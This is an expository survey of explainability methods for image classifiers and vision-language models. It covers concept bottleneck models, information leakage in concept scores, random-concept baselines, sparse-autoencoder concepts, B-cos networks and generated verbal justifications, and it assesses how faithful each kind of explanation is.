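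*Seeing or Knowing?* (2026) reports a similar result in three models that answer questions about images. The researchers gave the models pictures with an altered attribute, then rebuilt the pictures from the activations in the last layer. The rebuilt pictures still showed the alteration, and the outlines of their objects overlapped with those in the altered pictures by more than 0.86 out of 1, but the models' answers didn't reflect it. In the terms used for classifiers, the models represented the attribute but didn't use it.

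People also make mistakes on altered images, and nobody concludes that they lack the concepts. Burgert's participants lost almost a quarter of their accuracy when the 36 tiles were shuffled, though they presumably all had the concept of a cat. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026), strong distortion made people's errors less alike, so there isn't a single human pattern for a network to match. Perhaps the closest human counterpart to the stickered sign is the cartoon animal with one familiar part from the wrong species, which students misidentified more than half the time.

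## Classifiers built to decide through named concepts

Engineers can train a classifier to score a list of named concepts first and then compute the category from those scores alone, instead of looking for concepts in a finished classifier. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave this design its name. Researchers were already using it for faces and animals in 2009, but ordinary deep networks soon became more accurate than their models.

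### From image to concepts to category

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The first, $g$, is usually a deep network that takes the image $x$ and returns a list $s$ with one score for each concept. The second part gets only this list. In its simplest version it works like the last step of an ordinary classifier, with the named scores in place of the activations:

$$s = g(x), \qquad z_c = w_c \cdot s + b_c$$

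Suppose a model uses four concepts to classify three kinds of sign, and every constant $b_c$ is zero. Its input is a photograph of a stop sign half covered in wet snow. The concept scores and weights in this example are invented.

| Concept | Score | Weight for "stop sign" | Weight for "yield sign" | Weight for "speed limit" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| octagonal | 0.1 | 4 | −2 | −2 |
| red | 0.9 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
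| the word STOP | 0.2 | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| triangular | 0.6 | −2 | 4 | −1 |

Multiplying each score by its weight and adding the results gives 1.6 for "stop sign", 3.8 for "yield sign" and −2.8 for "speed limit". The softmax function turns these totals into probabilities of 0.10, 0.90 and 0.001, so the label is "yield sign". Anyone can trace that label to the concepts, since "triangular" added 2.4 points to its total, "red" added 1.8, and the other two concepts subtracted 0.2 each.

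A person looking at the photograph sees that the sign has eight sides, changes the score for "octagonal" from 0.1 to 1, and runs the second part again. "Stop sign" now gets 5.2 and "yield sign" 2.0, and the probability of "stop sign" rises to 0.96. The correction also shows that the model would have been right if it had given "octagonal" a high score.

But she left "triangular" at 0.6, so the model now uses values that describe a sign as certainly octagonal and probably triangular. A driver who learned that the sign had eight sides would immediately rule out a triangle. The model represents the two concepts as separate numbers, and nothing in its second part connects them.

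People understandably describe such models as explaining themselves. Training gives the concept "octagonal" its own place in the model, so nobody has to search the activations for it. The second part doesn't receive the image, so a grey post can affect the answer only by changing one of the four scores. The contribution of 2.4 is a step in the calculation, so it can't be a mistaken guess about it.

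But the first part is still an ordinary deep network. In effect, it classifies images as "octagonal", "red" and so on, and it doesn't explain those labels any more than an ordinary classifier explains the label "stop sign". The explanation is faithful only if the number labelled "octagonal" depends on the sign's shape.

### Birds and knees

Koh and colleagues tested the design on two image collections. One has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, for which they used 112 yes-or-no concepts, such as wing colour. The other has 36,369 knee x-rays, which the model had to grade for arthritis. Radiologists use the same ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, for this grading.

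They compared several ways of training. In independent training, the second part learns from the true concept labels and never meets the first part's mistakes until the model is in use. In sequential training, it learns from the scores that the first part actually produces. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to lower a combined penalty:

$$L = L_{\text{category}} + \lambda \sum_j L_{\text{concept } j}$$

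where $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count.

An ordinary network identified 82.5 percent of the birds correctly, compared with 80.1 percent for the joint model, 76.0 for the independent one and 75.7 for the sequential one. About 97 percent of the concept scores were right. On the knees, the joint and sequential models did slightly better than the ordinary network, with a typical error of 0.42 instead of 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 3. So deciding through named concepts can reduce accuracy only slightly or even improve it, at least where experts already have a good list of concepts.

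Koh and colleagues simulated an expert's corrections by replacing the model's predicted concepts with the true labels. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts cut the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. Corrections also helped with birds, but it took several to make a large difference. These results are optimistic because a real expert would sometimes be wrong about a concept.

Correcting the concept scores is also a good way to test whether their names are accurate. If the second part uses the "bone spur" score as information about bone spurs, replacing that score with the true value should improve the grade. In one joint model with a very small $\lambda$, using the true values made the grades slightly worse. That model's concept scores no longer matched their names well. Corrections also helped the knee model less when its second part was a simple weighted sum than when it was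 a small network, although the two versions were about equally accurate before correction. Koh and colleagues couldn't explain this drawback of the weighted sum, which is much easier to read than the network.

### Information in the decimals

Leakage occurs when concept scores carry information about the category beyond what the concepts' names mean. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) traces it to soft scores, which can take any value between "absent" and "present" even though a concept is one or the other.

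Suppose a model has to tell stop signs from fire engines using only one concept, "red". Both are red, so if the first part of the model could only answer yes or no to "red", the second part would have to guess. But the first part can learn to score stop signs at 0.98 and fire engines at 0.90. If the second part computes $100s - 94$ from the score $s$, stop signs get 4 and fire engines get −4, and every label is correct. The explanation for every stop sign is "because it is red", but the difference of 0.08 may have nothing to do with redness and could come from the sign's grey post. Rounding the scores to whole numbers makes both 1, and the model has to guess again.

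*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) puts the definition in terms of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If $C$ is the true concept, $\hat{C}$ the model's version of it and $Y$ the category, there is leakage when

$$I(\hat{C}; Y) > I(C; Y)$$

With equal numbers of stop signs and fire engines, the true concept "red" carries 0 bits of information about the category because both are red, while the score for "red" carries 1 bit, which is enough to determine the category. A score can also carry information about another concept, such as when the "red" score is slightly higher for octagons.

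Neither kind of leakage has to cause mistakes in the predicted concepts. In the example, the model predicts "red" correctly every time. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) warns that even accurate concepts can leak, and describes two ways to detect it. One is to keep only concepts known to be irrelevant to the category and measure how accurately the category can still be predicted. The other is to train a simple classifier twice, once on the true concept labels and once on the model's concept scores. If the scores predict the category better than the true labels do, they contain information besides the concepts. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) includes pairs of models that perform similarly on the usual measures of accuracy but leak different amounts.

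More elaborate designs can leak more. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs on a scale where zero means the concepts carry no extra information about the category. The basic concept bottleneck model scored 0.052. A concept embedding model, which represents each concept as a list of numbers, scored 0.098, and a model that represents each concept as a range of possibilities scored 0.108. The fourth scored 0.002, but only because it predicts the category from the image rather than from its concepts, so the concepts don't need to carry extra information. Each score comes from a single training run.

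*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) tested concept embedding models on the same collection of birds. It compared species predictions made from the lists of numbers inside the model with those made from the concept scores that a user sees. Predictions from the lists were more accurate by 5.3 percentage points when all birds of a species shared the same concept labels, and by 16.3 points when each photograph had its own. A user who reads "black wing: 0.9" therefore sees only part of what the model has stored under that name.

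Independent training removes one source of leakage. The second part of the model learns from the true concept labels, which are whole numbers, so it can't learn to use extra information in the decimals. On Koh's bird images, this model was four percentage points less accurate than the joint one, and reduced leakage may explain some of that gap.

### The right score for the wrong reason

A concept score can be free of leakage and still come from the wrong part of the picture. If every stop sign in the training images stands on a grey post and no other sign does, the first part of the model can score "octagonal" from the post alone. That score carries as much information about the category as the true "octagonal" label, so a test for leakage won't detect the problem. The score is accurate for images that follow this pattern but wrong for a stop sign on a wooden pole.

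The labels in the bird experiment made this more likely. The labels for individual photographs were unreliable, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If most crows in the collection have black wings, every crow gets the label "black wings", including one photographed with its wings out of view. The first part then lowers its penalty by scoring "black wings" from the beak, or from anything else that identifies the bird as a crow.

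Another experiment by Koh and colleagues suggests that concept scores can depend on the background. They cut out the birds and pasted them onto new scenes. During training, each species appeared in one kind of place, so robins might always appear against the sky. For the test, they shuffled the places. The ordinary network's accuracy was 37 percent, while the concept bottleneck models got between 50 and 52 percent. Koh and colleagues say the bottleneck models did better because many species share a concept such as "black wings", so the concept appears against many backgrounds.

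But the concept scores also got worse. About 7 percent were wrong, compared with about 3 percent on the original photographs, or roughly eight wrong concepts per bird instead of four. Some of the extra errors may have come from the pasting itself, but the colour of a wing doesn't depend on where the bird is standing, so a good share probably came from scores that depended on the background.

Other researchers have tried to trace concept scores back to the pixels, and *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) cites several of these attempts as evidence that the concepts may not be faithful to the image. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) states that there is still no systematic way to check whether a model has learned a concept as intended or through a cue that happens to accompany it.

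### Random words

A cheaper way to get named reasons is to skip the training. Menon and Vondrick (2022) had a language model list the visible features of each category and used CLIP to measure how well an image matched each one. The score for a category is the average match:

$$z_c = \frac{1}{|D_c|} \sum_{d \in D_c} \text{match}(x, d)$$

where $D_c$ is the set of descriptions for category $c$. For a stop sign these might include "a stop sign, which has eight sides" and "a stop sign, which is red". The method was more accurate than matching the category's name alone, and it seemed to supply its reasons as well, since a user could see which descriptions fitted the picture best.

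Roth and colleagues (2023) then replaced the descriptions with random words and strings of characters, and accuracy stayed about the same. A phrase like "a stop sign, which has jumbled ferry" helped about as much as the one about eight sides. Every phrase still contained the category's name, which probably accounted for most of the accuracy. Averaging over many phrasings also reduces the effect of any particular wording on CLIP's output, whatever the extra words mean.

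Random words produce the same gain in accuracy, so the gain isn't evidence that the method used the descriptions. CLIP may well still match "eight sides" better to an octagon than to a disc. To show that the eight sides matter, a researcher has to change the shape in the picture, or swap that description for a false one, and see whether the answer changes.

Random words can work in a trained concept bottleneck too, for a different reason. De Santis and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that, with enough concepts, random words match the accuracy of concepts that people or language models choose. The arithmetic is simple. Suppose a network has two activations and an ordinary classifier would compute the stop-sign score as $2h_1 - h_2$. Someone adds a layer with two meaningless concepts:

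$$\text{pizza} = h_1 + h_2, \qquad \text{Tuesday} = h_1 - h_2$$

Then $0.5 \times \text{pizza} + 1.5 \times \text{Tuesday} = 2h_1 - h_2$, so the bottleneck reproduces the original score exactly, even though its explanation is that the sign is somewhat pizza and very Tuesday. With as many concepts as activations, almost any set of names can do this, and about half as many concepts can be enough to come close.

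Allowing only a few concepts per decision did not solve the problem when De Santis and colleagues tested it on a method called VLG-CBM. They replaced the method's concepts with random phrases such as "bird pizza", and it still came close to the ordinary network's accuracy while using only one or two concepts per prediction. When labelling pictures, the method looked for each concept only in pictures of the species it was supposed to belong to, so a program that learned to detect "bird pizza" was learning to detect one species. When they had the method look for every concept in every picture, accuracy dropped considerably with both real and random concepts, and was only slightly higher with the real ones.

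### Concepts taken from the trained network

A list of concepts written in advance can be wrong for the job. For skin lesions, language models proposed "warm to the touch" and "medical report", neither of which is any use with a photograph. De Santis, a student at the Polytechnic University of Milan who did the work while visiting MIT, and his colleagues therefore start with what a trained classifier has already learned. Their method has four steps:

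1. A sparse autoencoder finds directions in the activations of the trained classifier.
2. For each direction, GPT-4.1 gets ten pictures that activate it strongly and ten that don't, and proposes a name. It may not use the name of a category.
3. GPT-4.1 then marks about 1,000 pictures per concept, noting whether the concept is present.
4. A new layer learns from these marks to score the concepts, and a weighted sum with mostly zero weights turns the scores into a category. The original network's weights stay fixed.

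The third step is needed because a name is only a guess about what a direction responds to. The new layer learns from pictures that match the name, so it should follow the name rather than the direction if the guess was wrong. Labelling cost about 14 cents per concept, and the method used 278 concepts for birds, 73 for skin lesions and 2,648 for ImageNet.

MIT News' *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions*, published in March 2026, reports that the researchers restrict the model to five concepts for each prediction. The limit in the paper is looser, because the researchers set only the average to five. For each image and category, De Santis and colleagues rank the concepts by the size of their contributions, ignoring sign, and count how many it takes, starting from the largest, to reach 95 percent of the total. In the snowy stop-sign example, the contributions to "yield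 sign" are 2.4, 1.8, 0.2 and 0.2. The largest two make up 91 percent of the total and the largest three 96 percent, so the count is three. The average covers all the categories, including the hundreds that the model rejects, so the winning category may need more than five.

The table gives the percentage of images each model labelled correctly, with the average count set to five.

| Images | Original network | De Santis and colleagues' method | Best earlier concept model tested |
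|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 76.7 | 73.7 | 69.1 |
| Skin lesions | 79.4 | 72.8 | 64.6 |
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 72.2 | 62.2 |

The new method easily beat the earlier ones but still scored three to seven points below the original network. Relaxing the limit on concepts recovers some of that loss but brings back the problem with names, as De Santis and colleagues found when they replaced the concept names in their own method with random words. On the birds, the real names gave better accuracy than random words when the method used an average of three to five concepts, but about the same accuracy with ten or more. Even under the strict limit, random words did much better than guessing, so some leakage remains. De Santis told MIT News that a model trained for performance "might secretly use concepts we are unaware of".

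The evidence that the scores measure the concepts they are named after is weaker. On the birds, the new layer gives a picture that GPT-4.1 marked as having a concept a higher score than one it marked as lacking it about 90 percent of the time, which shows that the layer learned GPT-4.1's marks. In a separate check, those marks agreed with human labels only 69 percent of the time, although the human labels were also unreliable. Some names also look odd. For moles, the model gave a little weight to terms about skin tone, perhaps because the program that highlighted the skin around the mole had slightly changed that skin's colour and GPT-4.1 treated the change as meaningful.

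Correcting concept scores by hand also works in this model. In one case, the first part of the model wrongly gave a high score to "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests", which led the model to label the image as basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer. When the researchers set that score to zero, the label changed to the correct one.

### Contributions that add up

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues, at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, take a stricter approach to faithfulness in FaCT. They also find directions with a sparse autoencoder, but keep it inside the network. The later layers receive only what the autoencoder rebuilds from its concepts, so no information can bypass those concepts.

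The layers themselves are of a special type called B-cos. A B-cos unit adds no constant, and it multiplies its weighted sum by a measure of how well the input lines up with the weights. In a simple version, with weights $w$ of length 1, the output is

$$(w \cdot x)\,|\cos(w, x)|$$

For any one image, a stack of such layers is equivalent to a single weighted sum. A category's score is then exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions, and each concept's activation is a sum of contributions from pixels. In one picture of a school bus, the concept for yellow contributed 4.3 percent of the score.

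Even when concept contributions add up exactly to the output, a concept's contribution can differ from the effect of removing it. For example, a unit with weights (0.6, 0.8) might receive two concepts with activations 3 and 4. The input lines up perfectly with the weights, so the cosine between them is 1 and the output is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, with the first concept contributing 1.8. Without that concept, the input is (0, 4), the weighted sum is 3.2 and the cosine is 0.8, so the output falls to 3.2 × 0.8 = 2.56. The output drops by 2.44 rather than 1.8 because removing the first concept also reduces the second concept's contribution from 3.2 to 2.56.

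Deletion is therefore a real test for FaCT. Using 400 ImageNet pictures, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues removed concepts in order of contribution, largest first, and compared this with removing them in the orders given by two older measures of importance. Scores and accuracy fell faster when the order came from FaCT's own contributions, so these do pick out the concepts that matter most.

In the earlier layers, removing only a few concepts made accuracy collapse. These concepts were active in every image, and the researchers suspect that they store something like an average picture. A concept that contributes to every image may be faithful, but it doesn't explain why the model classified an image as a bus rather than a lorry. When the researchers kept those concepts and repeated the test, FaCT's contributions still did better than the older measures.

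FaCT's accuracy was under 3 percentage points lower on ImageNet, and under 1 point lower on birds, than that of the same B-cos networks without the concepts. FaCT doesn't name its concepts, so a user has to look at pictures that activate a concept, with the relevant pixels highlighted, and work out what they have in common. In one study, 38 volunteers found these concepts much easier to interpret than the network's ordinary units, but still gave some of the concepts low ratings. A program that used CLIP to match concepts to common English words chose "balls" and "jerseys" for two that appeared in sports pictures, and "flexible" for one that the researchers describe as limbs. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues say that a faithful explanation may still be impossible to interpret.

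The same institute has since worked on the concepts' names. idw's *When AI reveals what it sees* (2026) describes a newer model that divides an image into patches, translates each patch into concepts with short labels, and shows which regions a result is based on.

### Six hundred and fifty reasons

PCBM-ReD, a method by Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, loses almost no accuracy. It starts from the lists of numbers that CLIP computes for images and phrases. A sparse autoencoder finds directions in the image lists. One language model describes the pictures that activate each direction, and another suggests concepts and marks them out of ten. A program then picks concepts that are good at rebuilding the images and don't duplicate one another. Each image $I$ becomes a weighted sum of the lists $t_j$ for the concepts' phrases, plus a remainder $r$:

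$$I = \sum_j s_j t_j + r$$

The method throws away the remainder and predicts the category from the sum, with the weights $s_j$ as the concept scores.

Its average accuracy over eleven collections of images was 86.97 percent, compared with 87.38 for a simple classifier trained directly on CLIP's activations. On ImageNet it was slightly more accurate than the simple classifier. But at least 650 concepts get nonzero weights for each image, and the user sees only three. This version of CLIP represents each image as a list of 768 numbers. Any 650 phrases that don't duplicate one another can rebuild most of such a list, whatever they mean, much as "pizza" and "Tuesday" rebuilt the stop-sign score. Gong and colleagues show that their concepts give better accuracy than a language model's list or a set of common dictionary concepts. Repeating the main test with random phrases would show how much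 the names contribute when the classifier uses this many concepts.

Gong and colleagues asked 39 volunteers whether the top concepts were visible in the image, whether they "faithfully describe the image", and whether they had a clear causal link to the label. The volunteers preferred PCBM-ReD's concepts to those of an older method on most image collections, though not on food. Their ratings measure whether the concepts are plausible. They can't show whether the classifier used those concepts, because nobody can tell from a photograph of a lorikeet whether "brightly colored plumage" produced the answer. Some of the published examples aren't very plausible. For instance, "An animal with a black-tipped tail" is among the top three reasons for calling one picture a cockerel and another a Tibetan terrier.

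The method's explanations also tend to leave out shortcuts, because Gong and colleagues told the language model to give low marks to shortcuts such as backgrounds, then dropped the low-scoring concepts. If CLIP recognises ducks partly by the water, water won't appear in the explanation, but information about it can still affect the decision through the weights of hundreds of other concepts. A user who wants to find shortcuts would be better off with FaCT, which keeps whatever concepts its autoencoder finds.

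### Is it still the same classifier?

These methods all explain classifiers that were built to be explainable. A hospital that already uses an ordinary network for skin lesions may want to know why that network classified a mole as harmless, and a concept bottleneck model made from it might classify the mole differently. On the birds, De Santis and colleagues' model was three percentage points less accurate than the original, so the two must disagree on at least 3 percent of the pictures. They could disagree on many more, because two classifiers that are each right 80 percent of the time can differ on as many as 40 percent of images if they never make a mistake on the same one. These papers mostly compare accuracy, which doesn't show how closely a copy follows the original. Showing that requires comparing the two models' answers, and the reasons for them, image by image.

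The usual reply is to replace the old model with the new one. The model that gives the explanation then also makes the decisions, so it no longer matters what the old network would have done. This is a good reply for anyone designing a system from scratch, whether for x-rays or for self-driving cars, where researchers have also tested a concept layer. It works best for tasks like grading arthritis, since the official grade is itself based on bone spurs and the space in the joint. The new model is a few points less accurate, and De Santis concedes that black-box models still outperform his. Whether the explanations justify that loss depends on what people can do with them.

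Koh and colleagues also argue that reading concepts from an ordinary network's activations works less well. When they tried this with the bird concepts, 9 percent of the readings were wrong, compared with 3 percent for the bottleneck models. They added that nobody could reliably change one concept in an ordinary network to see what happened. That objection is somewhat weaker now than in 2020, because researchers can erase a concept's direction from the activations, although this may disturb other concepts. The higher error rate may not be a reason to avoid reading the original network. If "hooked beak" is hard to find in its activations, the network may not represent hooked beaks very well, which its users would want to know.

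People change in a similar way when someone gives them the reasons in advance. The students who sorted cartoon bleebs and ramuses were much less easily misled by a familiar-looking part if Brooks and Hannah had given them a list of features at the start. Their answers fitted the list better, so the list explained their sorting better, though it did not become a better explanation of how students who had learned without it sorted.

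## Models that explain their classifications in words

People give their reasons in sentences, while a concept bottleneck model outputs a table of scores. Since 2016, researchers have trained networks to write sentences that justify a label. In the early systems, one component chose the label and another wrote the justification, but in more recent ones a single model does both. These sentences can be fluent and describe the picture accurately without naming anything that affected the label.

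### Sentences about birds

*Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) presents one of the first systems to explain its image classifications in words. In the paper's opening example, the system justifies the label "western grebe" with "this bird has a long white neck, pointy yellow beak, and a red eye".

The system uses an ordinary classifier that picks one of 200 bird species and is right 84 percent of the time. A text generator receives the classifier's activations for the photograph and the name of the chosen species, and produces a sentence word by word. The generator learned from five human descriptions of each photograph. Hendricks and colleagues point out that the people who wrote these descriptions were describing birds, not giving reasons for a classification.

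Training tries to raise the sum of two quantities:

$$\log p(w \mid I, C) + \lambda\, p(C \mid \tilde{w})$$

The first term is higher when the generator gives a high probability to the human sentence $w$ for image $I$ and species $C$. The second rewards the generator's own sentence $\tilde{w}$ if a separate program can work out the species from the words alone, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this reward. "This is a black bird" gets a small reward because it fits many species, and mentioning a bright red eye increases the reward. The program could identify the species from 59 percent of the system's sentences, compared with 22 percent of those from an ordinary captioning model.

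Neither quantity depends on what made the classifier choose the species. If the classifier recognised western grebes mainly by the water around them, a sentence about the long white neck would still get the highest reward, because that is how people describe western grebes. Hendricks and colleagues distinguish "introspection" explanations, which describe how a model reached its output, from "justification" explanations, which describe evidence compatible with the output. They chose justification because they thought it would be more useful to people who don't know how networks work.

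The generator can learn a great deal about a species without any picture. Hendricks and colleagues trained one version that received only the species name, so it produced the same sentence for every photograph of a species. Its sentences matched people's descriptions of the individual photographs slightly better than those from a version that received only the picture. Two experienced bird-watchers ranked the explanations from five versions for 91 photographs. The full system did best, with an average rank of 2.78, and the version that received only the species name came second, with 2.92.

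Hendricks and colleagues also deliberately gave the full system the wrong species name. When a photograph of a cliff swallow was labelled "painted bunting", the system described a small bird with a red belly and a blue head, which are the colours of a painted bunting but not of the swallow in the picture. So when the classifier makes a mistake, the system may support it with features that aren't in the image.

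Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018) warned in a follow-up paper, *Grounding Visual Explanations*, that a generator may learn to mention a common feature of a class "without even looking at the image". To address this, they generated 100 candidate sentences, split each one into phrases such as "red beak", searched the picture for each phrase, and kept the sentence whose phrases matched best. They trained the checking program on true sentences and altered copies, in which "yellow belly" might become "yellow beak". Human raters judged sentences for 2,000 photographs. Every phrase was correct in about 60 percent of the sentences picked by the checking program, compared with about half without it. One explanation still described a black-beaked bird as having a red beak, apparently because the bird was holding a red fruit.

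The 2018 system could also generate explanations of why a bird did not belong to another species. For example, one explanation was that a cardinal was not a scarlet tanager because it didn't have black wings. This doesn't show that black wings would change the classifier's answer, because the program found the phrase by listing features of a similar-looking bird from the other species and choosing the one that matched the cardinal's picture worst. Testing whether black wings matter to the classifier would require adding them to the cardinal in the picture and running the classifier again. The checking program makes the sentences describe the picture more accurately, but it runs after the classifier has chosen a label, so its choice among the 100 sentences doesn't affect the label.

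### Doubly right recognition

In *Doubly Right Object Recognition*, Mao, Teotia and colleagues (2023) proposed a stricter way to score recognition, in which an answer is "doubly right" only if both the label and the rationale are correct. The other possible outcomes are a right label with a wrong rationale, a wrong label with a right rationale, and a wrong label with a wrong rationale.

To score rationales, Mao and colleagues needed pictures for which the correct rationale was known. They had the language model GPT-3 list useful visual features for each category, then used Google's image search to find pictures of each combination, such as a peacock with a crest of feathers. They had CLIP compare each picture with sentences of the form "This is a photo of a peacock because there is a crest of feathers on its head", covering every pairing of category and feature. They counted the rationale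 as correct if the feature they had searched for appeared in one of the five best-matching sentences.

On ten everyday categories, the best version of CLIP gave both the right label and a right rationale for 43 percent of the pictures, and the right label with a wrong rationale for another 45 percent. On the 1,000 ImageNet categories, no version got both right for more than about 1 percent of the pictures, although the best one got the label right for half of them.

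That 1 percent makes CLIP look worse than it is. A picture found by searching Google for a peacock's crest will often show the long tail too, but the test counts a sentence about the tail as wrong. The ImageNet test had 5,810 features, so CLIP had many chances to pick one that was true of the picture but was not the one searched for. *Multi-Rationale Explainable Object Recognition via Contrastive Conditional Inference* (2025) addresses this by looking for several rationales per image. Still, some of CLIP's choices were clearly wrong. For example, it labeled one picture a hamster and gave the reason "used for storing clothes and other items".

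Mao and colleagues then trained a small set of extra inputs for CLIP, which they call a "why prompt", on pictures paired with rationales. This raised the doubly right score from 43 to 71 percent on the ten categories, and from 0.7 to 3.6 percent on the 1,000 categories. In the larger test, the share of correct labels fell from 43 to 25 percent, though accuracy on the original ImageNet photographs stayed at 59 percent.

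In this test, a rationale is right if GPT-3 listed it. For sashimi, the list included sushi rice, which sashimi doesn't have. A more serious problem is that even a perfect list would contain only what people usually say about a category. Kate Saenko's imaginary network labels every white object "dog". Shown a white dog, it would be doubly right if it cited the ears and fur, but would be marked wrong if it cited the colour white, its true reason. So the test can show that a model can't identify a hamster's usual features, but not why it called something a hamster.

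CLIP at least selects the label and the rationale together, since it matches the whole sentence with the picture. But that sentence includes the category's name, which may account for most of the match, as it probably did when random words worked as well as real descriptions.

### Five ways to ask for a reason

Models that answer questions about images can give a label and a reason in the same reply. In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (May 2026) tested how well four of these models do this. In each of 2,080 runs, a model received one or five labelled pictures from each of two, three or four categories, then classified a new one. The pictures showed flowers, pets, textures and everyday objects.

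The researchers asked for five forms of answer. The first was the label alone, the second added a short explanation in ordinary words, and the third added a list of visible features. For the fourth, the model had to write if-then rules based on the examples and choose the one that fitted the new picture. The fifth required statements in description logic, a formal language that lets a computer check whether a conclusion follows. The table gives the percentage of correct labels.

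| Form of answer | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen3 VL 8B | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 96.9 | 94.4 | 95.1 | 88.5 |
| Short explanation | 97.2 | 94.1 | 92.7 | 90.3 |
| List of features | 96.9 | 93.1 | 93.8 | 88.5 |
| If-then rules | 95.8 | 94.4 | 92.4 | 86.5 |
| Description logic | 96.2 | 92.4 | 83.0 | 88.9 |

Average accuracy fell at each step, from 93.8 percent for the label alone to 90.1 percent for description logic. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues conclude that explaining and deciding together is harder than deciding alone. But most of the drop comes from one model, Qwen3 VL 8B. Without it, the average falls only from 93.3 to 92.5 percent. Asking for a short explanation in ordinary words barely lowered accuracy, and Llama 4 Scout's accuracy on textures rose from 76 to 86 percent when it had to use description logic. The results seem to reflect how well small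 models write formal logic more than how giving a reason affects accuracy.

Another model, GPT-5 thinking mini, scored each explanation from 1 to 5 on nine qualities, such as whether every claim was visible in the picture and whether the features distinguished the chosen category from the others. It received the picture, the possible labels and the full answer. As a check, three researchers scored 192 of the runs, and their scores agreed fairly well with the model's on six of the nine qualities.

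But the judge could only check whether an explanation fitted the picture. Without access to the activations or altered pictures, it could not tell whether the features in the explanation had caused the label. If a model recognised a flower by its leaves but cited its petals, the judge would give it the same score as a model that had used the petals.

Explanations that picked out distinguishing features tended to accompany correct labels, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.35 for the three forms between the label alone and description logic. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues suggest that a model that has found the distinguishing evidence can both classify the picture and describe the evidence. That may be true, but the correlation could be partly because the judge could often have seen that a label was wrong, and it's hard to find features in a picture of a beagle that distinguish it as a pug. In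 preliminary experiments, the researchers also found correct labels with false explanations, such as a correctly identified flower described as having the wrong number of petals.

### Explanations from the classifier's own activations

Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *CAuSE*, tried to connect the explanation more closely to the classifier. Their classifiers take a picture and some text, such as a meme or a photograph with a question about it, and output only a label. CAuSE leaves the classifier unchanged and adds GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the explanation. GPT-2 receives the classifier's activations instead of the picture. The activations are converted into the form of a first word, and GPT-2 continues from there.

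This alone wouldn't make the explanation faithful. The bird system's generator also received the classifier's activations, and it still wrote about colours that weren't in the picture. CAuSE differs mainly in its training, which has three parts:

1. GPT-2 learns to reproduce explanations written by people, or by GPT-4o in the case of memes. This part uses only examples that the classifier labelled correctly.
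2. Another component condenses GPT-2's output into a list of numbers, and a copy of the classifier's final layers has to recover the classifier's label from that list. GPT-2's output therefore has to carry enough information to identify the label.
3. The training program takes some of the activations that one input produces in the final layers and puts them in place of those from another input. It does the same in the copy, and penalises any difference between the two resulting answers. This pushes the copy to react to internal changes as the original does.

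The test of faithfulness also changes activations. For each example, a program finds the most similar example that the classifier labels differently. It then adjusts the first example's activations until the classifier gives that other label, and passes the adjusted activations to the explainer. If the classifier's answer has changed from "yes" to "no", the explainer's answer should change too. A combined score, out of 100, also reflects how often the explainer produces a usable answer. With the VisualBERT classifier, CAuSE scored 40 on questions about photographs and 52 on memes, while GPT-2 with only the first part of the training scored 11 and 39.

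CAuSE follows the classifier's label better than plain imitation of human explanations does, but the score compares only labels, and users want to know the reasons. In one example, the classifier answers yes when asked whether a storm is going on, and CAuSE produces "yes because it is black and white". Bandyopadhyay and colleagues think this may expose a shortcut, with the classifier relying on the photograph's lack of colour. The score can't confirm this because it checks only the "yes". Someone could test the reason by colouring the photograph and asking the classifier again.

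Some failures show why the other explanations need checking. For an antisemitic meme, CAuSE produced the classifier's correct label, "offensive", but explained that the meme promotes negative stereotypes about Muslims rather than Jews. GPT-2 had probably learned that sentences about offensive memes often continue that way, which is the same problem as with the painted bunting.

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues checked the explanations against LIME, a method for estimating which words and parts of an image influenced an answer. They had another model rank the explanations by how well they fitted LIME's estimates. CAuSE came first on all three collections of examples, but narrowly. It averaged between 1.01 and 1.15 on a scale from 0 to 2, while the best alternative averaged between 0.87 and 0.98.

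CAuSE's sentences were often less like the ones people write. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues call this a trade-off between faithfulness and plausibility, since a classifier doesn't have to reach its answer the way a person would. They have a point, but a sentence can differ from human explanations without being faithful. Another of CAuSE's outputs begins "This answer bathroom is a bathroom because", which probably doesn't reflect how the classifier identifies bathrooms.

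### Does a model know more about itself than an observer does?

CAuSE is still a second system that describes the first, like the friend who inspected the driving model. A single model that both classifies the picture and writes the explanation is reporting on itself, but its explanation might have no better basis than an outsider's guess. In the experiments on choosing homes, people described their own priorities more accurately than observers who had seen all their choices did. Researchers have looked for a similar advantage in language models.

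In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own behaviour. For example, a model might have to give the second character it would output if asked to continue "Near the summits of Mount". If it would continue with "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The model has to answer without writing out the continuation first. They then trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour, and compared the two on new kinds of question.

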